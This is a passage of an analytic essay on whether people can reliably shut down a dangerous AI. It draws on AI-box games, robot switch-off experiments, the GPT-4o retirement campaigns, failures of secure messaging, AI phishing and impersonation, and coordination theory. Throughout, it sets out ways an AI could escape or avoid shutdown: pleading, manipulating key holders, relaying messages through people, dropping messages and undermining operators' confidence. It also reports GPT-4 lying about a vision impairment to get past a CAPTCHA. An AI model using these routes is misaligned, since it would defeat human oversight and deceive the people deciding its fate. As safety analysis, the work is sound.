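On the other hand, the AI players were ordinary people with a few hours and nothing real to offer, so it is a little alarming that they ever won. I think the games refute the common argument that someone who can't imagine being persuaded is safe. Several gatekeepers who felt certain of winning lost, and others felt they had come close to losing. The games don't show that most people would give in, and they can't show how a careful professional would behave with lives at stake.

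### The 1% argument

Some people who discuss the games think the exact success rate hardly matters. If an AI has even a 1% chance of persuading a gatekeeper who can turn off every other protection, the whole arrangement is at most 99% secure. Strengthening the other protections doesn't help, because the gatekeeper can still be persuaded to turn them off.

The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the protections that the gatekeeper controls. Suppose a second barrier fails 10% of the time, independently of the first. If the gatekeeper can open it, the risk is still 1%. If the gatekeeper can't, both barriers have to fail, and the risk is 0.1%. So the argument is partly a reason to give the gatekeeper less power.

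Repeated attempts raise the risk less if the AI makes them all on the same person than if it makes them on different people. If one person in 100 would always give in and the other 99 never would, a series of 100 attempts on a single gatekeeper would have a 1% chance of succeeding. A facility that hired 100 different gatekeepers over the years would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of hiring at least one who would give in.

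Another reply is that an AI with a 1% chance of escaping may not try. Few prisoners would attempt an escape with those odds if the penalty for failure were death. Defenders of the argument answer that prisoners in terrible conditions do attempt such escapes. Both cases depend on how bad confinement is compared with freedom. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, a 1% chance is worth taking only if staying in the box is worth less than 1% of being free. Making confinement fairly good for the AI could therefore lower the risk, if we knew what it wanted.

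Repetition works against a running system that is trying to avoid shutdown, because it has to win every time the gatekeeper considers stopping it. A boxed AI needs to win only once, since people may never be able to get it back. If a running system wins 99% of these decisions and they are independent, its chance of surviving 100 of them is only about 37%. This helps the gatekeeper if a late shutdown still works. But if the system needs just one more day to spread beyond the reach of the switch, only one decision matters, and the system has a 99% chance of winning it.

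Nobody knows whether a gatekeeper would fail 0.01%, 1% or 50% of the time. Being 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% would require about 300 realistic trials without a failure. The recorded games fall far short of that, and no trial can include a real superintelligence.

### People asked to switch off a robot

Researchers have also observed people who were told to switch off real machines, though these were much simpler than a superintelligence. In an early experiment, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), 49 people played a puzzle game for eight minutes with help from a cat-like robot. The instructions said that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When an experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to do so, the robot began to beg them not to. Its speech slowed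 as they turned a dial towards "off".

All 38 people with usable results switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been helpful and polite, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Two of the four conditions had only eight people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results with great care. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the begging made. Bartneck later told WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) that participants had argued with the robot and apologized to it, insisting that they really had to switch it off, and then still hesitated.

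Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of a robot's plea not to be switched off in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. They recruited 89 people, nearly all students, and analyzed data from 85. Each participant spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, saying it was scared that it would not wake up again.

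| Robot | What people heard from the experimenter | Tried to switch it off | Average hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begging (Bartneck and colleagues) | An instruction | 38 of 38 | 12 to 35 seconds, depending on the robot |
| Objecting (Horstmann and colleagues) | An option | 30 of 43 | 10.0 seconds |
| Silent (Horstmann and colleagues) | An option | 41 of 42 | 4.7 seconds |

One scripted objection raised the share of people who left the robot on from 2% to 30%. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had been given a choice, so compassion doesn't explain the whole effect.

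The robot's friendliness made no significant difference to whether participants switched it off. Half of them met a robot that joked and talked about itself, and the other half met one that stuck to its task. The longest hesitation, about 14 seconds, came when the task-focused robot objected to being switched off. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea confused people because the robot had shown no emotion before. A system that had only ever written technical reports could confuse an operator in the same way by pleading not to be shut down.

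The objection also made people with a favorable view of robots hesitate longer, but had no clear effect on people with a strongly unfavorable view. This is slightly worrying, because people who choose to work with AI systems presumably tend to like them.

Leaving the robot on was harmless, so the 30% is a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency. The contrast between the two experiments may be more useful, since everyone switched the robot off when told to, but many left it on when the choice was theirs. The robots and procedures also differed in other ways, but other studies fit the same pattern. In one that Horstmann and colleagues describe, a robot replaced the victim in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Participants felt sorry for it, but all of them followed orders to give it the maximum electric shock. A gatekeeper with a clear instruction to stop the system under stated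 conditions would therefore probably be harder to sway than one with complete discretion. The same obedience would be a problem if the system could influence whoever gives the instructions.

Researchers are still running such experiments. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people sorted screws beside a robotic arm that had greeted them with a gesture. A researcher then asked them to turn the arm off to prevent overheating. For some participants, the arm made a specially designed movement as it shut down. At the end, the researchers had everyone talk about a recent positive experience, in case the shutdown had upset them. But an arm that moves, or a robot with a few scripted lines, is very different from a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for a year.

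### The campaigns to save GPT-4o

For chatbots, some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's decision to remove the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested. Some preferred the way GPT-4o wrote or had built their work around it, and others thought of it as a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned and signed petitions again, but OpenAI went ahead in February.

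Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned any of this. OpenAI had trained it partly on people's approval, and in April 2025 withdrew one version for being too flattering. Millions of pleasant conversations were enough to create a group of people who resisted its removal. Their protests kept the model available for about six months, while a misaligned superintelligence might need a delay of only a few days.

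The comparison has limits. OpenAI was replacing one product with another and faced no emergency, so it had little to lose by giving in. It would presumably have been firmer if GPT-4o had been copying itself onto other people's servers. The second campaign came when few people still used the model, and it failed. A system that a large share of the population relied on would have more defenders, possibly including the gatekeeper's employer or spouse. Even a gatekeeper who felt nothing for the system could find it hard to disappoint all of them.

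### When a plea might deserve a hearing

The plea in pinkgothic's game was a moral argument, and moral arguments are sometimes right, so a gatekeeper who gives in to one may not be a weak point in the system. If an AI system has interests of its own, isolating or erasing it could wrong it, and a gatekeeper who had learned to ignore everything it said would never find out. One reader of the log thought that even a boxed AI that wasn't superintelligent could get out by convincing people it was sentient, because sooner or later somebody would release it.

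Another reader replied that an AI would be very unlikely to be sentient unless somebody had deliberately made it so, and that a sentient AI would be more likely to be dangerous. Even if the reader is wrong, a system with interests can still be dangerous. People have interests too, and societies still lock up people who are dangerous. A dangerous system could make the same plea, which makes the gatekeeper's decision difficult.

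Operators can take the plea seriously without obeying it by stopping the system without destroying it. If they keep the weights and a record of what the system was doing, they can switch it off now, let other people consider its case, and restart it if the case is good. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Being able to pause a system might also make the gatekeeper's job easier. Participants in the 2007 and 2018 experiments didn't have that option. In the first, they believed they were erasing the robot forever, and in the second, the robot said it was afraid of never waking up.

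A pause could still be a loss to a system that cares about what it is doing now, and a system that expects nobody to restart it has no reason to find the offer comforting. But people can usually undo most of the damage from a mistaken pause, while they may be unable to undo any of the damage from leaving a dangerous system running. Pleas on behalf of somebody else are probably harder to handle. If a system warns that switching it off will cut power to a hospital, the warning may be true, and the gatekeeper can't wait until after the shutdown to consider it.

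## What secure communication protects and what it leaves to people

A gatekeeper who hears that a shutdown would cut power to a hospital could phone the hospital and ask. This helps only if the call reaches the hospital and the person who answers knows whether the warning is true. Cryptography can ensure the first condition but not the second. This is the main basis for premise 3 of the argument, that secure channels do not keep a superintelligence's influence out.

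### What the mathematics guarantees

In a typical secure messaging app, every user has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The private key stays on the user's device, and the public key is available to everyone. When Alice writes to Bob, her app uses Bob's public key to scramble the message so that only Bob's device can unscramble it. This is called end-to-end encryption, and it keeps the message secret even from the company that runs the service. Real apps add several steps to this process.

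A digital signature shows where a message came from. Alice's device calculates it from the message and her private key, and Bob's device checks it against her public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter or signed with a different private key. Encryption and signatures together guarantee secrecy, integrity (nobody altered the message) and authorship. One premise of the argument is that these guarantees hold even against a superintelligence.

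The result of a signature check depends only on the message, the signature and the public key. Suppose Alice signs a message saying that the AI system is safe and should stay on. She might do this after a careful investigation, because someone has threatened her, or because the system has spent a week giving her false but plausible reasons. In each case, Bob's device receives the same words with a valid signature, so it accepts the message. A better signature scheme couldn't distinguish these cases, because they differ only in why Alice wrote the message.

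A valid signature proves only that somebody used Alice's private key, and that person is usually but not always Alice. To check the signature, Bob also needs Alice's real public key. His app normally gets it from the company's server, and a dishonest or hacked server could supply an attacker's key instead, which would let the attacker read and change everything the two of them send. Häring, Grohs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* that encryption cannot provide authenticity unless the users do something themselves.

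People can let a secure channel down in four ways, and the cryptography gives little warning of most of them:

| What goes wrong | What the cryptographic checks show |
|---|---|
| Someone reveals the contents, or gives away access to their account | Usually nothing |
| Someone accepts an impostor as a colleague | Nothing, unless people compare keys |
| Someone turns a protection off or ignores a warning | A problem, but nobody acts on it |
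| A genuine colleague sincerely sends a false message | Nothing, because the channel is working correctly |

### Revealing the contents

Encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but the sender or recipient can still show it to someone else. Spies have exploited this. *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (BfV and BSI, 2026), a joint warning from Germany's domestic intelligence service and its cybersecurity agency, describes phishing attacks in which the attackers posed as a messaging app's support staff and asked people for the PINs that protect their accounts. *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the attackers had contacted nearly 14,000 accounts by January 2026.

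In March, a US warning, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), attributed the campaign to Russian intelligence and reported that it had compromised thousands of accounts worldwide. The attackers mainly targeted Signal, an app that many officials and journalists use because of its strong encryption. They took over accounts without breaking the encryption or the app. Someone who takes over an account can read its messages, see its contact list and write to other people in the owner's name. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) reports that by June the attackers were also asking for the recovery keys that unlock a user's stored past messages.

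*Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that one victim was a former vice-president of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, so professional experience with espionage is evidently not enough protection. The attack's success rate is unclear because the 14,000 contacts and the thousands of compromised accounts come from different countries' reports and cover different periods.

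None of this required AI, but AI makes such attacks cheaper. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent personalized phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails an AI produced on its own, and 56% for emails by an AI with human help. The AI clearly did well, but with about 25 people in each group, it could easily be somewhat better or worse than the experts. It also researched its targets by itself and produced an accurate profile in 88% of cases.

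*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which used the email addresses of 7,700 people to look up personal information about them. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, the personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. At that price, an attacker can send personalized messages to the assistants and relatives of the most important targets as well as to the targets themselves.

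This looks like an exception to the finding that tailoring adds little to political persuasion. A voter can agree with an argument written for everyone, but a request to open a document has to look meant for the recipient. The effect was smaller when researchers asked people for their impressions instead of counting clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated how convincing messages were out of 100, and the most personalized messages scored only 7.6 points higher than the least personalized ones.

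A click alone does not compromise an account, and key holders would presumably have better equipment and training than the people in these studies. But they could also reveal a discussion without any attacker, for example by asking an AI assistant to tidy up their notes from it. If the assistant runs on the system whose shutdown they discussed, that system receives the notes even though the discussion was encrypted.

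### Accepting an impostor

An attacker who has taken over an account can pose as its owner. In November 2026, about half a dozen journalists received Signal messages in the name of a German colleague, according to *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026). It is unclear whether any of them fell for it. *Фішингова кампанія через Signal і Telegram націлена на європейських журналістів та активістів* (h.ua, 2026) reports that three journalists at *Le Monde* received a video conference invitation from another journalist's hijacked account. Because that account was genuine, checking its keys the year before might not have protected them.

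If the attacker instead controls the server or the connection, people can detect the interception by comparing keys, either scanning a code on each other's phones or reading out a long number. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, tested whether people manage to do this. They asked 36 pairs of friends to exchange a credit card number over three popular apps, making sure that they were really talking to each other and that nobody else could read it. Pairs who had heard only about the general threats succeeded 14% of the time. Most of these pairs made video calls or asked questions that only their friend could answer. Pairs who had also learned why comparing keys matters succeeded 79% of the time.

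So a little instruction helps a great deal, and key holders could get much more. Better design helps too. For *Action Needed!*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues modified a later version of Signal, which led 90% of participants to the right screen, according to Häring and colleagues. But people almost never compare keys in ordinary life, as *Sounds Good?* (2024) notes. The apps also only support comparing keys in pairs, so thirty key holders would need 435 comparisons. At the 7.8 minutes that a comparison took in the 2017 study, each key holder would spend nearly four hours on it, and would have to repeat part of the work whenever somebody got a new phone.

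Häring and colleagues tried to make their 18 participants care more about the result by having them play whistleblowers under an authoritarian government, who had to contact journalists and could go to prison for a mistake. The study mainly tested a new verification method, which caused trouble for only one participant. Another six failed to notice an interception for other reasons. The danger was imaginary, but the whole point of the task was to check who was on the other end.

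Some newer designs show the user a colleague's social media profiles instead of a long number. Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena (2026), in *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, examined what happens if the server that supplies the profiles is dishonest. Thirty people, most of whom described their security skills as proficient, had to decide whether profiles belonged to a man called Bob. They accepted 96% of the profiles representing the real Bob, 93% of the fakes, and only 2% of those that obviously belonged to somebody else. They spent about 31 seconds on both real and fake profiles, so haste doesn't explain the result.

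The 93% is less surprising than it looks because the researchers had created the "real" accounts as well, and the fakes copied everything the app displayed, so participants had almost nothing to go on. The more useful result is Alatawi and colleagues' proof that whenever an attacker can copy everything the app shows, and the user has no independent knowledge to check it against, the user will accept the impostor exactly as often as the real person. Key holders who have worked together for years have plenty of independent knowledge, but a judge, a grid operator and a foreign official who first hear from each other during an emergency have very little.

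People who do know each other tend to rely on a familiar voice or face, as the friends in the 2017 study did, but this is getting riskier. Alatawi and colleagues mention an older experiment in which imitated voices reading out security codes passed as genuine about half the time. The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials. That summer, somebody used commercial software to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style and contact foreign ministers, partly over Signal. Officials described the attempts as unsuccessful.

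AI can also pose as a human in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then had to say which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. Posing as a stranger is much easier than posing as a colleague of ten years. An AI that had read the colleague's messages from those ten years would have a lot to imitate, but nobody has tested this kind of impersonation on people with a serious reason to be suspicious.

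An impostor can also pose as a new acquaintance. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants messaged partners for a week without knowing that some of them were AIs. They trusted the AI more than the humans, and 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the humans. A key holder might never approve a shutdown on the word of a friend they met online last week, but they might well tell that friend that they had a stressful day at work and why.

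### Waving warnings through

A security check doesn't protect people who ignore its result. Vaziripour and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 28 computer science students used Signal while somebody intercepted their messages. Four clicked through the warning, eight couldn't find the screen for comparing keys, and only seven verified their partner correctly.

AI agents, which often have to ask for permission before they act, now provide much more evidence of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests. Most requests are harmless, so this does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was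 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have paid more attention. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so people do push back when the question seems worth thinking about. A request to shut down a major AI system would presumably get more thought than the sixtieth request to run a command.

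Human approval can fail for reasons other than fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who decided on each action let through about 40% of those seven. Another group, who could set standing rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything, let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the agent asked.

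Real users show similar habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched off permission requests, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect only habit, tiredness or a need to get on with the work, rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to do something after a refusal, so even a carefully considered refusal may not stop them.

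These results bear on shutdown rules as well as messaging. If people get less careful with repetition, a procedure like OpenAI's, which gives responders 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm, is weakest after a long run of false alarms, whether they come from a badly tuned monitor or from a system that benefits from them. Monthly alarms may not tire people as quickly as requests that come every minute. Yan's result is probably more worrying, because a rule that requires asking a person when it could require stopping moves the decision to the moment when the system has the most influence over it.

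### Sincere messages that are false

Better software and training could prevent much of this, but they would do little about a key holder who has come to believe something false and honestly reports it to the others. She sends the message from her own account, nobody alters it or listens in, and her colleagues have compared keys with her in person. If they asked her whether she was telling the truth, she would sincerely say yes.

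No experiment has followed people from a conversation with a persuasive AI into a secure discussion with colleagues, so the evidence for this failure is indirect. Participants in the British persuasion experiments changed their views after a short chat and could not tell which partners were making false claims. Some of them would probably have repeated those claims to a friend in good faith. It is much less clear whether an engineer would do the same with a claim about a system they had worked on for years.

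Secure channels could even make the problem worse, because people rightly give more weight to a message from a colleague they trust than to an anonymous rumor. Suppose Bob thinks a system is safe with probability 0.3, and three trusted colleagues each write that it is safe. Bob knows that each of them usually gets such questions right, 80% of the time, whether the system is safe or dangerous. One such judgement multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. How far Bob should change his mind depends on where the three judgements came from:

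| Source of the colleagues' judgements | Odds that the system is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent investigations | 3/7 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 27.4 | 96% |
| One report that all three have read | 3/7 × 4 = 1.7 | 63% |
| The system, which would have convinced them either way | 3/7 = 0.43 | 30% |

Bob sees the same three signed messages in every row. If he wrongly assumes that his colleagues reached their views independently, he will be almost certain of something he has no good reason to believe. He can ask them how they know, which might well expose the shared report. It is less likely to expose an impression that each of them picked up over months of working with the system, since people often can't say where an impression came from.

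Organizations made this kind of mistake long before AI, and cryptography isn't meant to prevent it. Its guarantees also help people who are right. If one engineer finds real evidence that the system is dangerous, a secure channel lets her send it to everyone without the system blocking it, changing it or forging a retraction. That is a large benefit, and premise 3 shouldn't obscure it. But the other key holders still have to decide whether to believe her or the three colleagues who disagree.

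### People as messengers

An AI without access to a channel may still reach it through someone who has access. The best-known example of an AI getting a person to act for it is from a GPT-4 safety test that OpenAI published in 2023. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A worker on the errand site TaskRabbit jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

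*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers testing the model suggested hiring a worker, provided the TaskRabbit account, did all the clicking and typing, and nudged the model's reasoning when it got stuck. News reports made it sound as if the AI had hired a human on its own initiative. The model did come up with the lie about its eyesight itself. The case is therefore good evidence that a 2023 model could make up a convincing excuse, but not that it could have organized the errand.

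Newer models need less help. In a simulated job at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 used a junior employee as a go-between without anyone suggesting it. Agents may not need to persuade anyone either, because they can pay people. Services such as RentAHuman, which appeared in early 2026, let AI agents hire people for physical errands. The person may know that the customer is an AI but not what the errand is for.

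Some people willingly carry messages for chatbots. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users, many of them talking to GPT-4o, whose chatbots had taken on a mystical persona. These users posted texts online that their chatbots had written, including prompts for bringing out a similar persona in other people's chatbots and texts that seemed to be meant for other AIs to read. The posts are public, so there is little doubt that people did this. Lopez interprets the personas as parasites that use people to spread. That interpretation doesn't require the chatbots to plan anything, since a text that moves its readers to copy it will spread anyway, as chain letters did.

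A superintelligence might be able to use such people to get information into and out of a closed group, but this remains conjecture. Between meetings, a member would have to talk to an AI or to somebody under its influence, let something slip, and bring back whatever they heard in reply. Each step is ordinary enough, but nobody has documented the whole sequence. People are also slow messengers who forget things and get them wrong. An AI that depended on them might manage one exchange per meeting, instead of one every few seconds.

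### Meeting face to face

Key holders could avoid some of these risks by meeting in a closed room without devices, as in the proposal for secure rooms, or by talking over a line with no connection to the internet. In the room, they would recognize each other by sight, so a cloned voice could not fool them. The AI also could not hear their doubts or answer them. This matters because much of AI's advantage in the persuasion experiments came from long, immediate replies packed with facts.

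A meeting would also expose some kinds of deception. If a system privately tells each of five key holders that the others will refuse to act, they can discover the deception by meeting and asking each other. More generally, an AI that tells people different stories risks being caught when they compare notes. It could avoid this by telling everyone the same story, but then it could no longer tailor the story to each person.

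The usual objection to relying on secure communication is that people join the discussion with beliefs they formed outside it. Most of what they know about the AI comes from its logs, its test results and the monitors that watch it, and other AI systems may have written the summaries. If everyone has read the same misleading summary, comparing notes will make them more confident in it. The objection seems right, but secure communication still makes manipulation harder. The AI has to do its persuading in advance, before it knows who will attend or what they will ask, and it can't respond if somebody brings unexpected evidence.

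Beliefs that people bring in from outside also fade, but probably too slowly to help in an emergency, since the effects in the persuasion experiments took weeks or months to wear off. A group that withdrew to a room for a weekend would keep most of its recent impressions.

Face-to-face meetings weaken premise 3. They keep out eavesdroppers and impostors, and they interrupt the AI's conversation with the people deciding whether to shut it down. But they can't undo the effect of what the AI has already told those people. Nor can everyone who matters attend. The decision has to reach data center operators, internet carriers and utilities, whose staff have been free to talk to anyone during the meeting, including the AI.

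People in the room can send someone to check a claim in person. If the AI has warned that a hospital will lose power, somebody can drive there and ask to see the backup generators, and the answer will not depend on anyone's phone or on anything the AI has told the key holders. It is much harder to check in person what a system is trying to achieve, or whether the copies in one building are the only ones.

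## What a group needs in order to act together

After key holders leave a secure room, they still have to act, often at the same time as people who were not in it. Premise 4 of the argument is that a shutdown needs enough people to share the belief that the system must stop and to act on it together. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied how groups coordinate in this way, mostly using imagined cases about generals and revolutions. Their results support the premise much better for some shutdown procedures than for others.

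### Knowing what the others know

Suppose a system keeps running unless the operators of two data centers cut the power in the same hour. An operator who acts alone loses her job and achieves nothing. Even if both know the system is dangerous, each will act only if she expects the other to, and that expectation depends on what she thinks the other believes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls a fact mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. The fact is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, every student in a class might know that the instructor will be late but think that nobody else does. If one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, the class learns nothing new about the instructor, but the students learn that the others know it too.

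The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* points out that a false public statement can produce common belief but not common knowledge. People can coordinate on common belief just as well, so a false reassurance that everyone hears together could get a whole group to stand down.

The encyclopedia also describes a model by the economist Michael Chwe, which shows that whether a group acts can depend on who talks to whom. Four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three people take part, counting themselves. They sit in a square, and each learns only how willing the two neighbors are. Everyone then knows of three willing people, which is enough, yet nobody acts. Anna doesn't know whether Carl, who sits opposite her, is willing. If he were unwilling, Ben, who talks only to Anna and Carl, would know of just two willing people and would stay at home, and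 Dana would do the same. Anna therefore cannot count on Ben or Dana, so she stays at home, and the other three reason the same way.

If Anna, Ben and Carl instead all talk to one another, and Dana talks only to Carl, there are still four links. But the first three now have common knowledge that three people are willing, so they act.

Key holders who exchange private messages in pairs could end up like the people in the square, even if every message is genuine. A meeting avoids this. Chwe also found that close-knit groups do better when action needs few people, and that looser ties, which reach further, do better when it needs many. A closed meeting is therefore better suited to a switch that a handful of colleagues control than to a shutdown that depends on utilities and foreign governments.

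### When a confirmation can go missing

The two generals' problem is the standard example of how hard it is to create common knowledge at a distance. In the version in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone suffers a catastrophic defeat. The generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp.

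The northern general sends word that he will attack at dawn. He doesn't know whether the messenger got through, so he wants a confirmation. The southern general sends one, but she doesn't know whether it arrived, and without it he might stay put. So she wants him to confirm that he received it, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some plan did guarantee it, and take the version with the fewest messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, and so must attack either way. The recipient must then attack even without the message, because otherwise the sender would sometimes attack alone. But then the last message was unnecessary, and the plan did not have the fewest messages. That leaves only a plan with no messages, in which the generals cannot tell each other anything.

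*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) turns the story into a game with probabilities, which can be adapted to an off switch that Alice and Bob must both press. The system is dangerous with probability 0.2, and only Alice finds out whether it is. If it is dangerous, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so the average exchange is about 100 messages long. Alice and Bob each see only how many messages their own computer has sent. Stopping a dangerous system together is worth 1 to each of them, pressing alone or when there is no danger is worth −2, and waiting is worth 0.

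Neither of them ever presses, for the following reasons:

- If Bob has received nothing, he is 99.75% sure that there is no danger, so he waits.
- If Alice has sent one message and heard nothing back, either her message or Bob's reply went missing. The chance that it was hers is 1/1.99, or just over 50%, and in that case Bob waits. Even if he would press in the other case, pressing is worth at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2 = −0.51 to her, so she waits.
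- If Bob has sent one reply and heard nothing more, the chance that his reply went missing is again just over 50%. Alice would then have heard nothing back and would be waiting, so Bob waits too.

The same step works after any number of messages. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing, and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. Nine key holders who met only in overlapping subgroups could therefore face the same difficulty.

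Secure channels do not solve this problem, because encryption cannot guarantee that messages arrive. An AI that controlled part of the network could deliberately drop some of them.

The result depends on the payoffs. If the loss from pressing alone were 0.5 instead of 2, and Alice expected Bob to press as soon as he heard from her, pressing would be worth about 0.497 − 0.251 = 0.25 to her even before he replied. Bob would know this when her message arrived and would press too. The chain of doubts starts only if the loss from acting alone is about as large as the gain from succeeding together, or larger.

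### Why real groups still manage to act

People often coordinate by message, and Lederman thinks it would be absurd to call them irrational for it. He imagines the generals telling their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". He also cites several experiments on close variants of the problem, in which many participants took the risky action after a limited number of messages.

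Lederman's explanation is that the proof assumes too much about what the generals believe of each other. Each has to believe that the other is rational, meaning that he attacks only if he expects the other general to attack too, and each has to believe that the other believes this, and so on without end. Lederman proves that if this chain stops at any finite depth, the generals can rationally attack without common belief that they will. A real general who has just received his fourth message would probably think that anyone sensible would attack after three, so the other general will attack and he should too.

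A group can act on much less than common knowledge. Each member only has to be confident enough that the others will act. With the original payoffs in the off-switch game, pressing is the better choice if the probability p that the other person presses satisfies p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2, that is, if p is above two thirds. Each person's estimate of p is an ordinary belief about a colleague, and it can be wrong. A system could keep two people from pressing by lowering their estimates to 60%, without persuading either of them that the system was safe.

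How people hear the news also matters. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the chain of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If each of the mediator's two messages has a 1% chance of going missing, someone who receives one can be 99% sure that the other person did too. Provided that people press when they hear the alarm, pressing is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, and it remains worthwhile until a third of the messages go missing. A single alarm sent to everyone at once can therefore work better than a hundred confirmations back and forth, but everyone then depends on whoever controls the alarm.

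Delayed messages are less of a problem than lost ones. On the traditional definition, a fact becomes common knowledge only if everyone learns it at the same instant, which strictly speaking never happens, even when two people shake hands on a deal. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proposes a definition without this requirement, based on what the sender knows when sending the message and what the recipient knows when receiving it. Under this definition, a note sent by carrier pigeon creates common knowledge even if it takes seven or eight hours, provided the pigeons always arrive.

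In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. A messenger leaves around noon, takes between one and two hours, and is certain to arrive, so both can safely start preparing. The new definition does not help players of the email game, whose messages can be lost. For a shutdown with a deadline several hours away, a courier who is certain to arrive may be better than an instant network that might lose the message.

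### Traitors and honest mistakes

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a group can agree when some of its members are traitors. The traitors represent broken computer components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. In the story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

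With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the second tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But a loyal second lieutenant who had been ordered to retreat would have to obey for the same reason, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

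A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the other two reports are still correct. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they see the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. Nine key holders could cope with two traitors, and thirty with nine. Lamport and colleagues prove that approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, is no easier.

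Signatures that nobody can forge change this. A lieutenant can no longer misreport a loyal commander's order, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them. The loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are, as long as they can reach one another without relying on traitors to pass messages on. A shutdown order that has to go through one manager at a power company would not meet that condition if the manager were a traitor.

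Digital signatures expose key holders who tell different stories to different colleagues. They don't expose a key holder whom an AI has persuaded, because she tells everyone the same thing. She follows the procedure perfectly and her signature remains valid, but for the purpose of stopping the system she has become faulty. The group can still reach agreement, but it may agree to leave the system on.

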